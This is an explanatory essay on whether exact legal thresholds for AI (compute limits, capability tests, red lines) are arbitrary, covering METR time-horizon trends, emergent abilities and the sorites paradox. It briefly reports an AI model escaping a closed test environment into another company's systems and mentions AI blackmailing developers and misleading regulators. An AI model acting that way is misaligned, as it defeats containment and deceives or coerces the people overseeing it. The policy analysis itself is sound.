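# Bright-Line Thresholds for AI When Capabilities Grow Continuously

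## What is a bright-line threshold, and why are AI thresholds called arbitrary?

A bright-line threshold is a legal limit exact enough that anyone with the measurement can tell which side a case falls on. Speed limits and voting ages are examples. Several AI laws now contain such limits, as do AI companies' safety policies and some treaty proposals. Critics call these limits arbitrary because AI systems improve in small steps, so an exact limit has to fall between two systems that are nearly the same.

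Suppose a developer trains one general-purpose model with 0.99 × 10^25 arithmetic operations and another with 1.01 × 10^25. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", and it classifies models with such capabilities as posing "systemic risk" (European Commission, *Article 51*). EU law therefore presumes that the second model poses systemic risk but not the first, although the Commission may still designate the first on other grounds. The developer may contest the presumption by pointing to what the second model can actually do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Until that succeeds, the developer owes safety duties for the second model that it does not owe for the first. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission can evaluate models,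 restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

### What the number counts

A computer trains a model by repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it until its outputs fit the training data. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition. Training compute is the total number of these operations, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP (one FLOP is one sum or product of two numbers with a decimal point). News reports often mistakenly add "per second", which describes a speed rather than a total.

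An iPhone 14 performs 15.8 trillion operations per second, according to a16z's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter in which the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) opposed a Californian bill. At that rate, one phone would need about 20,000 years to reach 10^25. Even the 2% gap between the two models above, 2 × 10^23 FLOP, is large in absolute terms. By the letter's figures, fewer than ten models in 2021 had used more than half that amount in their entire training. But the letter also cites an estimate that the compute used to train AI models grows 4.1-fold a year, which is about 2% every five days.

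Lawmakers count operations to identify frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time. The AI Act similarly defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*). A model can therefore leave the frontier without changing, when better ones appear.

A compute threshold is a limit on training compute, which can be measured and serves as a proxy for danger, which cannot be measured directly. A capability threshold is based on what the model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without help. Capabilities are closer to what people fear, but they are harder to measure and cannot be measured before the model exists, whereas a developer can estimate compute before training starts.

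### Red lines and the people who want them

A red line is a limit on AI behaviour, capability or use that nobody may cross, whatever safeguards are in place. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post by campaigners on the OECD's AI policy site, separates limits on uses from limits on behaviours. A ban on mass surveillance restricts the people who deploy a system if it is a limit on use. If it is a limit on behaviour, the system must be designed to refuse to track people, even when its owner asks.

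Three appeals have carried the idea into international politics. In March 2024 scientists from China and the West met in Beijing under the name International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They proposed five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
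- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would do any of these things.

The scientists also asked governments to register models and training runs above "certain compute or capability thresholds", and named no number.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed in September 2025, at the opening of the UN General Assembly. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run it, and more than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. The signatories ask governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" red lines by the end of 2026. The organisers do not endorse a particular list, but their examples include handing nuclear launch authority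 to an AI, weapons that kill without meaningful human control, AI that replicates itself without authorisation, and any system that its operators could not shut down immediately if they lost control of it.

The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, took up the demand in a speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026. In *HRC 63*, Türk (2026) urged countries that host or supply AI companies to unite around "agreed red lines", and described AI that escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers as "too powerful". OpenAI had already confirmed in July that one of its models had escaped a closed test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*.

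Some red lines are more absolute than a threshold set at a number of operations. Handing over launch authority, for example, is a distinct act. But several of the Beijing lines depend on words of degree, such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious". The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by Stuart Russell and co-authors, says a good red line should be well defined and measurable, but concedes that advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define because its effectiveness depends on the recipient's intent and knowledge. The OECD post expects the typical red line to begin as two boundaries, one around what is definitely acceptable and one around what is definitely not, and expects experts to then narrow the grey area between them. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, the record of a closed session of 76 experts in London in December 2025, lists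 "Arbitrary Thresholds" first among the hurdles to any limit on AI that improves itself. Participants noted that AI systems already help to train other AI systems and that the process is continuous, so any stopping point will be contentious.

Some limits called red lines are really capability thresholds. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" of a model that reaches a critical level of skill at cyberattacks. The promise lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and then the company may cross the line.

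### The quarrel over 10^26

The sharpest public dispute about such a number took place in California in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to evaluate them for safety before release and to be able to shut down any model still in their possession. It covered models that took at least 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train. President Biden's 2023 executive order had already set 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for reporting models to the federal government. The threshold in EU law is ten times lower, at 10^25.

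ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* quotes Ben Horowitz, co-founder of a16z, attacking the 10^26 threshold on a podcast. He asked what would happen if that were "the size of the model you need to, like, cure cancer", and complained about limits on "how much math you're allowed to do". Neither law set such a limit. *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024) pointed out that SB 1047 required no licence and banned no model for its size. A developer who needed 10^26 operations to cure cancer could have used them, but would have had to complete a safety evaluation before releasing the model.

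Wiener defended the 10^26 threshold as "a clear way to exclude" models that, on the evidence at the time, could not cause critical harm. Developers had tested the models then on the market for highly hazardous capabilities, and all of those models were below the threshold. His argument was that testing had given no cause for alarm below 10^26 and that nobody had yet had the chance to test models above it, which does not require danger to begin at that number.

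Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for the bill, conceded more. He told ABC News that the FLOP count was "sort of the best thing we have", and said the thresholds could legitimately be criticized for not capturing exactly what regulators want to capture. But he thought this was a poor argument for doing nothing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of September.

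### The argument from small differences

None of them spelled out the reasoning that makes an exact number look arbitrary in the first place. It can be put like this:

1. Two models whose training compute differs by 2% are almost equally dangerous.
2. The law should not treat two models very differently if they are almost equally dangerous.
3. Developers can train a model with any amount of compute, so wherever a legislature draws a line, two models that differ by 2% can fall on opposite sides of it.
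4. A bright line treats models on opposite sides very differently.
5. So every bright line treats some possible pair of models in a way that the law should not.
6. So no bright line is justified.

The argument does not depend on the number 10^25, so moving the line does not help. It does not depend on compute either, and applies equally to a capability threshold such as a score on a test of hacking skill. Premise 1 is a factual claim about how AI capabilities grow, while premise 2 is a claim about fairness, and someone could accept either without the other. The step from 5 to 6 also requires an unstated assumption that one badly treated pair is enough to condemn the whole line.

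The argument is persuasive in large part because it can be repeated. Suppose the first model in a series is trained on 10^23 FLOP and each later model uses 2% more than the one before. The series reaches 10^26 FLOP after about 350 steps. If no single step justifies a change in legal treatment, it seems that the last model should be treated the same as the first. Philosophers call this a sorites series, after an ancient paradox about heaps of sand.

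### Four complaints behind one word

People who call an AI threshold arbitrary often mean something other than this argument. They may have any of at least four complaints in mind, and a threshold can be open to one without being open to the others.

The numbered argument expresses the *neighbouring-cases objection*, and the models at 0.99 and 1.01 × 10^25 are its standard example. The objection is that a small real difference between models leads to a large difference in their legal treatment. Better science would not remove this problem. If engineers could measure a model's danger directly on a scale from 0 to 100, and a legislature set the limit at 60, the law would still treat a model at 59.9 differently from one at 60.1. Answering the objection requires either explaining why a law may treat nearly equal cases differently or making the difference in treatment smaller.

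Other critics accept that a line must be drawn somewhere but question the number chosen. This is the *choice-of-number objection*. The EU and California, for example, had similar concerns but set training-compute thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 respectively. At 4.1-fold growth a year, training compute takes about twenty months to grow by this factor of ten. A defender of a threshold needs a reason for choosing that number, or a reason to think that the exact number hardly matters within some range.

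The *wrong-measure objection* is that the law counts the wrong thing. Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, compared training compute to the steel in a car, which helps to tell a sedan from a truck but reveals little about what the vehicle can do. (Midha is a partner at a16z, which had invested in nearly 100 AI companies.) The computer scientist Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, found "no clear scientific support" for compute as a proxy for risk. Horowitz's remark about cancer is a version of the same objection, since a count of operations does not distinguish a model that cures from one that kills. A general defence of exact limits does not answer this objection, which can only be settled by evidence about how closely an AI model's danger follows its training compute.

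According to the *out-of-date objection*, a number may be right today but will soon be wrong. The example in a16z's letter is the American export controls of the 1990s, which restricted the sale of "supercomputers" slower than a present-day smartphone. Those controls limited the speed of machines, while SB 1047 counted a total, but both used fixed numbers that can become outdated. A compute threshold can become outdated in two opposite ways. As computing gets cheaper, more developers cross the line, including small ones that nobody meant to regulate. As training methods get more efficient, models below the line come to match those above it, and the law doesn't cover them. Midha conflates the two, arguing that the threshold would "quickly expand to cover many more models" because later models will do as much with fewer operations. Efficiency alone has the opposite effect. Yacine Jernite of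 the AI company Hugging Face cited only efficiency, telling ABC News that the metric was already growing obsolete because developers were doing more with smaller models. Addressing this objection requires some procedure for revising the number.

Addressing one complaint about a threshold can leave the others unresolved or even make them worse. Wiener amended SB 1047 so that a new state office could change the 10^26 figure from 2027 onward. That addresses the worry that the number will become outdated, but models just above and just below the revised number would still be nearly alike, and the law would still count operations. The amendment also gave the bill's opponents a new objection. Under a heading that called the thresholds both arbitrary and shifting, a16z replied that the office would have "unchecked discretion" over the number.

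## Do AI capabilities rise smoothly?

The argument from small differences starts from the factual claim that two models whose training compute differs by 2% are almost equally dangerous. Compute and the other inputs to training produce a model with some average score across many tests. That average summarizes the model's abilities at particular tasks, such as breaking into a certain kind of network. Danger is the harm that those abilities make possible in the world. Training inputs can increase smoothly while the average score jumps, and the same can happen between the average and a particular ability, or between an ability and the danger it creates.

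### METR's time horizon

The best-known evidence of steady progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, regardless of how long the model takes.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. They assembled 170 tasks that take a person anywhere from one second to 30 hours. One is to pick the shell script out of four file names (3 seconds), and another is to make a program for testing stock trades run 30 times faster (8 hours). They timed professionals on most of the tasks and ran each AI model about eight times on every one. Then they fitted a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

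p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

By this measure GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Between those releases, the horizon of the best models doubled roughly every seven months. METR (2026) called that trend smooth, and got the same doubling time after enlarging the set of tasks. Progress has since sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 they reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

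Suppose a legislature is choosing between a limit of 40 hours and a limit of 50. The difference is log2(50/40), or about 0.32, of a doubling, which is about five weeks of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. Models at the two limits would also perform much alike. Kwa and colleagues found that a model's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes four times in five, is about a fifth of its 50% horizon, which implies a β of about 0.86. At that value, a model with a 40-hour horizon would complete a 45-hour task 47% of the time, and one with a 50-hour horizon would complete it 52% of the time. This is good evidence for the neighbouring-cases objection. It also somewhat weakens the choice-of-number objection, because the industry would reach the two limits about five weeks apart.

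The trend is known much more precisely than any single model's place on it. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, discussed METR's time horizon estimate of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current pace, that interval covers about 13 months of progress. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however one treated the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A regulator could therefore know quite well how fast models were approaching a 40-hour limit and still be unable to tell whether a particular model had crossed it.

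The way task difficulty is measured matters too. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises with human time much as METR assumed, so the finding matters more for interpreting the past trend than for setting a limit at 40 hours.

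### Bends in the trend

Averages over many tests can also change pace. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, compared how well several curves fit four measures of AI ability, including one from METR. On three of the four, the best fit was two straight lines, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as older models. The fourth measure, which tests models on machine-learning problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI cautions that the other three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can therefore train models intensively.

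An industry average can also hide what happens at one company. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models each sped up about twofold, but OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025.

A sharper bend appeared in 2026 in pretraining loss. Pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, teaches a model to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, fitted two connected lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

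gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep stretch may be partly OpenAI catching up. Whatever the cause, METR's fit has a change of slope and no sudden drop, so models close together in time still have similar losses. A steeper slope mainly strengthens the out-of-date objection, since any fixed number will become outdated sooner.

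Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indices of capability show no break in test scores to match the bend in loss. METR's researchers hypothesize that the mismatch arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

Pretraining loss also does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and developers' software rewards success, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Models with similar loss can therefore differ widely in capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Those scores appear to be on Epoch AI's scale, where Claude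 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150.

### Sudden gains on single tasks

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether particular abilities appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. In one of the paper's examples, arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on short sums until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then accuracy rose steeply.

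Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness often came from the scoring. For example, a sum counts as correct only if every digit is right. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the steep rise in GPT-3's scores became gradual. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring methods that give little or no partial credit.

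Suppose a task has 50 steps, one mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right with probability q then completes the task with probability q^50.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 50 steps | Number of steps it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 7 |
| 0.97 | 22% | 23 |
| 0.99 | 61% | 69 |

Raising the success rate per step by nine percentage points takes the model from almost certain failure to probable success. The last column works like METR's time horizon and roughly doubles whenever the error rate halves. A steady fall in the error rate can therefore produce a smooth trend in time horizons and an abrupt rise in the success rate on any one long task.

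*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, applied the same idea to METR's data, treating a model as having a constant chance of failure for each minute that a task would take a person. This assumption only approximates the data. It implies an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, whereas Kwa and colleagues measured a quarter to a sixth. Models can also recover from some mistakes, and they have become better at doing so. Kwa and colleagues examined about 30 failed runs from each of two models, and found that a version of GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of its runs, while the later model o1 did so in only 2.

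Partial credit explains the jump, but the jump can still matter. A student who gets one digit of a sum wrong deserves some marks, but an attacker who completes 49 of the 50 steps needed to take over a network may gain very little. The middle column of the table is the right one for someone worried about that attack.

Later work also found jumps that remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compares models of several sizes trained on different amounts of data. On some tests, even with continuous scoring, the models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, after which they improved. The level was similar for models of different sizes, which suggests that loss predicts these abilities better than size does. But the researchers found this level by testing trained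 models, and it applied only to some tasks.

### Two jumps in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules players have to discover for themselves. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026 and reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve all of it, while frontier models scored under 1%. The foundation later reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model had scored 62.7% by early September.

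That figure is for the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. In November, the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with OpenAI's, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Switching harness added 37 points to GPT-6 Astra's score, while the new version added fewer than 8 on the standard harness.

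An earlier case suggests why. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condense it when it grew too long. With these settings, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. A legal limit of 80% on ARC-AGI-3 would have caught GPT-6 Astra with one harness and missed it with the other, so a capability threshold has to specify the test setup as well as the score.

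The cybersecurity capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made a jump closer to the kind regulators fear. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a software flaw. The version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. An earlier internal version of Mythos Preview had been very close to GPT-5.5, so much of the gain came between two versions of the same model.

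Epoch AI found no clear jump of this kind in discovering flaws. In May, reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 average, but spending on the search had also risen sharply. In curl, a heavily audited program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

The gains also looked larger on longer tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported continued improvement on self-contained hacking challenges and "significant improvement" on multi-step simulated attacks. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in one simulation in three of ten attempts, as Epoch AI notes, and no other model had completed it. Given the 50-step arithmetic, a moderate gain in reliability would probably produce this pattern, but the pattern does not prove that reliability was the cause.

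Danger can rise faster than either of the abilities behind it. An attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it, so if models were already good at finding flaws, a leap in their ability to exploit them gives attackers what they lacked. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz thought that Mythos was roughly on trend for a model of its size, but that its hacking skills had crossed into "quite scary" territory. Both can be true, since the harm also depends on how fast defenders repair their software and who has access to the model.

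### How much smoothness the objection needs

The neighbouring-cases objection can still hold despite all of this evidence. It requires only that a model just below any proposed line can be nearly as dangerous as one just above it, which can be true even if progress bends, accelerates or rises steeply. In the 50-step example, raising accuracy per step from 98.5% to 98.6% raises the chance of success only from 47% to 49%.

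If a legislature knew in advance where a real break in capabilities would occur, it could put the line there. Nobody has found such a point for the danger of AI models. The jump at Mythos Preview became visible only after Anthropic had built the model, and nobody has tied it to a particular amount of compute.

Premise 1 needs a qualification. Two models whose compute differs by 2% are likely to be almost equally dangerous if their developers trained them in the same way and users run them with the same software. Otherwise they may differ a great deal, as GPT-4o and o3 did despite their similar pretraining loss, and improvements in training methods will produce more such pairs. This does little to help defenders of a compute threshold, because critics can then object that the law uses the wrong measure.

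The objection is weaker when applied to actual cases. Developers can train a model with any amount of compute, but they release distinct versions. By the estimates Cotra gives, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about twelve. A limit at six, eight or ten hours would have separated the two in the same way, and neither would have been very close to it. If every release were a step of that size and fell at random relative to the limit, a given developer would have about a 5% chance of releasing a model within 2% of it. The chance that at least one developer does so is higher when there are many, and higher still if companies aim to finish just below the limit.

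## What does the sorites paradox prove about drawing a line?

The sorites argument seems to show that there is no place to draw a line in a series of small steps. Unlike the neighbouring-cases objection, which is about fairness between two models, it applies to the whole series, so a legal limit would face it even if no developer ever released a model close to that limit.

The sorites paradox starts from the premises that one grain of wheat is not a heap and that adding a single grain never turns a non-heap into a heap. It follows that a million grains are not a heap. Historians usually credit the puzzle to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, and its name comes from *soros*, the Greek word for heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) describes the paradox as involving an ordered series of cases, a tiny difference between neighbours, and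 a word that is true at one end of the series and false at the other.

### From code completion to automated research

AI research provides an example of such a row. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. In an online discussion of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaigner defended a red line on self-improvement as a way to stop superintelligent AI at an earlier stage. A reader pointed out that AI companies already use AI to write code, help design hardware and run evaluations. If the ban covered only fully autonomous self-improvement, companies might comply by having a person rubber-stamp the AI's decisions, without slowing down much. Otherwise, the reader suggested, someone would have to measure how autonomous the research was and draw the line at "only somewhat autonomous".

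To put this formally, let S(k) be an AI system that does k out of every 10,000 hours of a company's AI research, while people do the rest. S(1) completes lines of code as programmers type. S(10,000) conducts all of the research with no human. The paradox then goes:

1. S(1) is not self-improving.
2. For every k from 1 to 9,999, if S(k) is not self-improving, then S(k+1) is not self-improving.
3. So S(10,000) is not self-improving.

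The first premise is the base case. Philosophers call the second a tolerance premise, because it implies that a small change never affects whether the word "self-improving" applies. It combines 9,999 "if" statements. Modus ponens is the rule that anyone who accepts "A" and "if A, then B" may conclude B. Applying it to S(1) gives S(2), applying it to S(2) gives S(3), and the 9,999th application gives S(10,000).

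The same reasoning works in reverse. S(10,000) is self-improving if anything is, and removing one hour of AI work at a time never changes that, so the code-completion tool is self-improving too. Together, the two arguments would prove that a ban on self-improving AI covers none of these systems and also covers all of them.

Most philosophers blame the tolerance premise for the paradox. The logician George Boolos observed that the premise fails even without the long chain, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* explains. Anyone who accepts premise 2 must also accept "if S(1) is not self-improving, then neither is S(10,000)", which is plainly false. But in standard logic, if premise 2 is false, there is some k for which S(k) is not self-improving and S(k+1) is. A difference of one hour of research in 10,000 would then decide whether something is self-improving, which is also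 hard to believe.

### Four theories of vagueness

*Epistemicists*, such as Timothy Williamson, believe there is an exact step, perhaps from S(6,213) to S(6,214), at which a research aid becomes a self-improving system, but that nobody can ever find out which step it is. Williamson argues that this is because a word's meaning depends on how all of its speakers use it, and slightly different usage would have put the boundary somewhere else. Someone who called S(6,213) a mere aid would therefore be right by luck rather than knowledge. People can know that a system is not self-improving only when the next one in the row is not self-improving either.

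Epistemicism keeps standard logic, but it implies that our loose use of "self-improvement" fixes a boundary precise to the hour. Even its defenders grant that this is counterintuitive. They reply that someone who bet, for each of the 9,999 steps, that it is not the boundary would have to lose one bet, since the row starts with an aid and ends with a self-improving system. They conclude that each step should be given some small probability of being the boundary, and that people arrive at the paradox by rounding that probability down to zero.

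*Supervaluationists* think that the meaning of a vague word is incomplete and that people could make it precise in many admissible ways. They count a statement as true if it is true on all of them. Suppose the admissible boundaries for "self-improving" range from 3,000 to 7,000 hours. Then S(2,000) is not self-improving, S(8,000) is, and "S(5,000) is self-improving" is neither true nor false. It is also true that some step in the row turns an aid into a self-improving system, because every admissible boundary creates such a step, but this is not true of any particular step.

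Critics find this combination evasive because it accepts that there is a cutoff but denies that any particular point is the cutoff. Still, supervaluationism gives lawmakers a useful distinction between making a vague word precise and changing its meaning. A legislature that sets the limit at 5,000 hours makes the word precise in one of the ways its use allows, while one that sets it at 50 hours gives the word a different meaning.

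For *degree theorists*, truth itself comes in amounts between 0 and 1. Suppose "S(k) is not self-improving" has degree 1 for the code-completion tool, degree 0 for S(10,000), and loses about 0.0001 at each step. On a standard rule, due to the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, an "if" statement has the degree

min(1, 1 − a + b)

where a is the degree of the "if" part and b the degree of the "then" part. Each of the 9,999 statements in premise 2 then has a degree of about 0.9999. They seem true because they very nearly are, but the small losses add up over the row until nothing is left of the conclusion.

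Treating truth as a matter of degree fits the feeling that autonomy grows gradually, but it has odd results. On the usual rule, a statement joined by "and" is as true as its less true half, so "S(5,000) is self-improving and S(5,000) is not self-improving" comes out about half true, although it is a contradiction. Someone also has to explain where the numbers come from. The theory still has sharp lines, such as the one between complete truth and 0.9999. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury complained that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it".

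*Contextualists* say that what a vague word applies to shifts with the context in which people use it. In Diana Raffman's 1994 account, anyone who compares S(5,000) with S(5,001) side by side will put them in the same category. But a safety board that has to judge every system in the row, one by one, will at some point switch from "aid" to "self-improving". When it does, it will also become inclined to count the last few systems it judged as self-improving, so it never treats two neighbours differently at the same moment. Each "if" statement is therefore true while the board is considering that pair, but no single context makes all 9,999 true together.

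Opponents object that this account describes how people judge the systems, whereas the paradox concerns the series of systems itself, which would exist even if nobody judged it. The account still identifies a real hazard, because a board that compares each new system only with the previous one will never find a difference.

None of these four theories leaves premise 2 completely true of the whole row at once. A few philosophers have instead accepted the paradox, including Peter Unger, who argued in 1979 that words like "heap" apply to nothing. A critic of AI thresholds could take the same position, but "dangerous" and "arbitrary" are also vague, so the critic would have to give them up along with the threshold.

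### The edge of the grey area

A natural compromise is to draw two lines instead of one. A law could permit what is clearly an aid, forbid what is clearly self-improving, and make special provision for borderline cases. The post on the OECD's site describes a similar approach when it predicts that red lines will begin as two boundaries.

"Clearly an aid" is also vague, just as nobody can say exactly when the twilight between day and night begins. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, meaning that the borderline region has borderline cases of its own. The range of 3,000 to 7,000 hours used above was therefore a simplification, because a single hour cannot separate the clear aids from the doubtful ones any more than it can separate aids from self-improving systems. Adding more categories does not help, since any finite number of them "just delays the inevitable", in the words of the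 *Vagueness* entry.

Some philosophers, including Crispin Wright, think higher-order vagueness is an illusion. They cite as evidence that ordinary speakers never mention borderline borderline cases. Defenders answer that speakers avoid repeating the word because it is confusing, and that the repeated phrase still means something. For anyone writing a law, the defenders seem to be right, since "borderline" is itself open to a sorites argument, hour by hour. A grey zone may still be useful, for example to make the jump in duties smaller, but somebody will have to choose its edges.

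### Whether the theories matter to law

Legal philosophers disagree about whether lawyers need theories of vagueness. Stephen Schiffer, who has his own, went to a symposium on vagueness and law hoping to apply it. In *A Little Help from Your Friends?* (2002), he reported that such theories, "even if true, have nothing to offer jurisprudential concerns about vagueness", and that he thought a few platitudes were enough.

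Timothy Endicott takes the opposite view in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication* (1997), arguing that vague language leaves some legal questions without a right answer, so judges cannot always apply the law or treat like cases alike. His argument requires epistemicism to be false, because epistemicism implies that a vague law always has a right answer, however hard it is to find. Asgeirsson, in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, retells one of Endicott's examples, in which the law requires prosecutors to bring defendants to court "within a reasonable time". A row of defendants have identical cases, except that each has waited one day longer than the last. A single day never makes a delay unreasonable, yet unless the courts try everyone or nobody, they must try one defendant and release the next.

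The law in this example contains no number, yet it treats two nearly identical people in opposite ways. An AI law that replaced 10^25 operations with a phrase like "unreasonably powerful" would still face the neighbouring-cases objection, and it would hide which neighbouring cases it was going to separate.

In a summary of a talk at the University of Pennsylvania, the epistemicist Roy Sorensen argues that judges lie when they rule on borderline cases, though he sympathises with them. He supposes that the singer Michael Jackson's $3 million bail in 2004 fell in the grey area of what counts as "excessive". Nobody could then know whether it was excessive. Most people could leave the question open, but a judge has to rule, and so has to assert something that no one can know.

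The usual reply is that a ruling does more than report what is already true. When a judge finds bail excessive, the finding changes the defendant's legal position, and in hard cases it may also make new law, as Lanius points out in *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?*. Jason Glenn's *May Judges Sometimes Lie?* (2007) allows that such judges may be insincere in a very minimal sense but denies that they lie. This seems right, and it applies with more force to legislatures, because a parliament that sets a limit of 5,000 hours makes no claim about what was already true of S(5,001).

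Silk, in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, argues that the choice between theories of vagueness settles much less than Endicott and others assume. In one example, a town bans "vehicles" from its park, and a judge must decide whether the ban covers skateboards. Scott Soames argued that the ruling should depend on the ban's purpose. Skateboards may enter if the aim was to reduce pollution, but not if it was to prevent crowding. He thought epistemicists cannot explain this, because they believe the question of whether a skateboard is a "vehicle" already has a definite answer, which the judge should try to guess. Silk replies that the purpose for which lawmakers used a word may be among the facts that fix its hidden boundary. Silk also describes two coherent legal systems. One lets judges rule either way in borderline cases even though epistemicism is true, and the other tells judges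 to treat the law as settled even though epistemicism is false.

Silk's argument is persuasive for the purpose of drafting an AI law. Under a ban on "self-improving AI", the company that owns S(5,000) does not know whether its system is banned. The four theories explain this uncertainty differently, but none of them would help the company's lawyers. The company needs a decision, which the courts will have to make if the legislature has not.

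### Finding a line and making one

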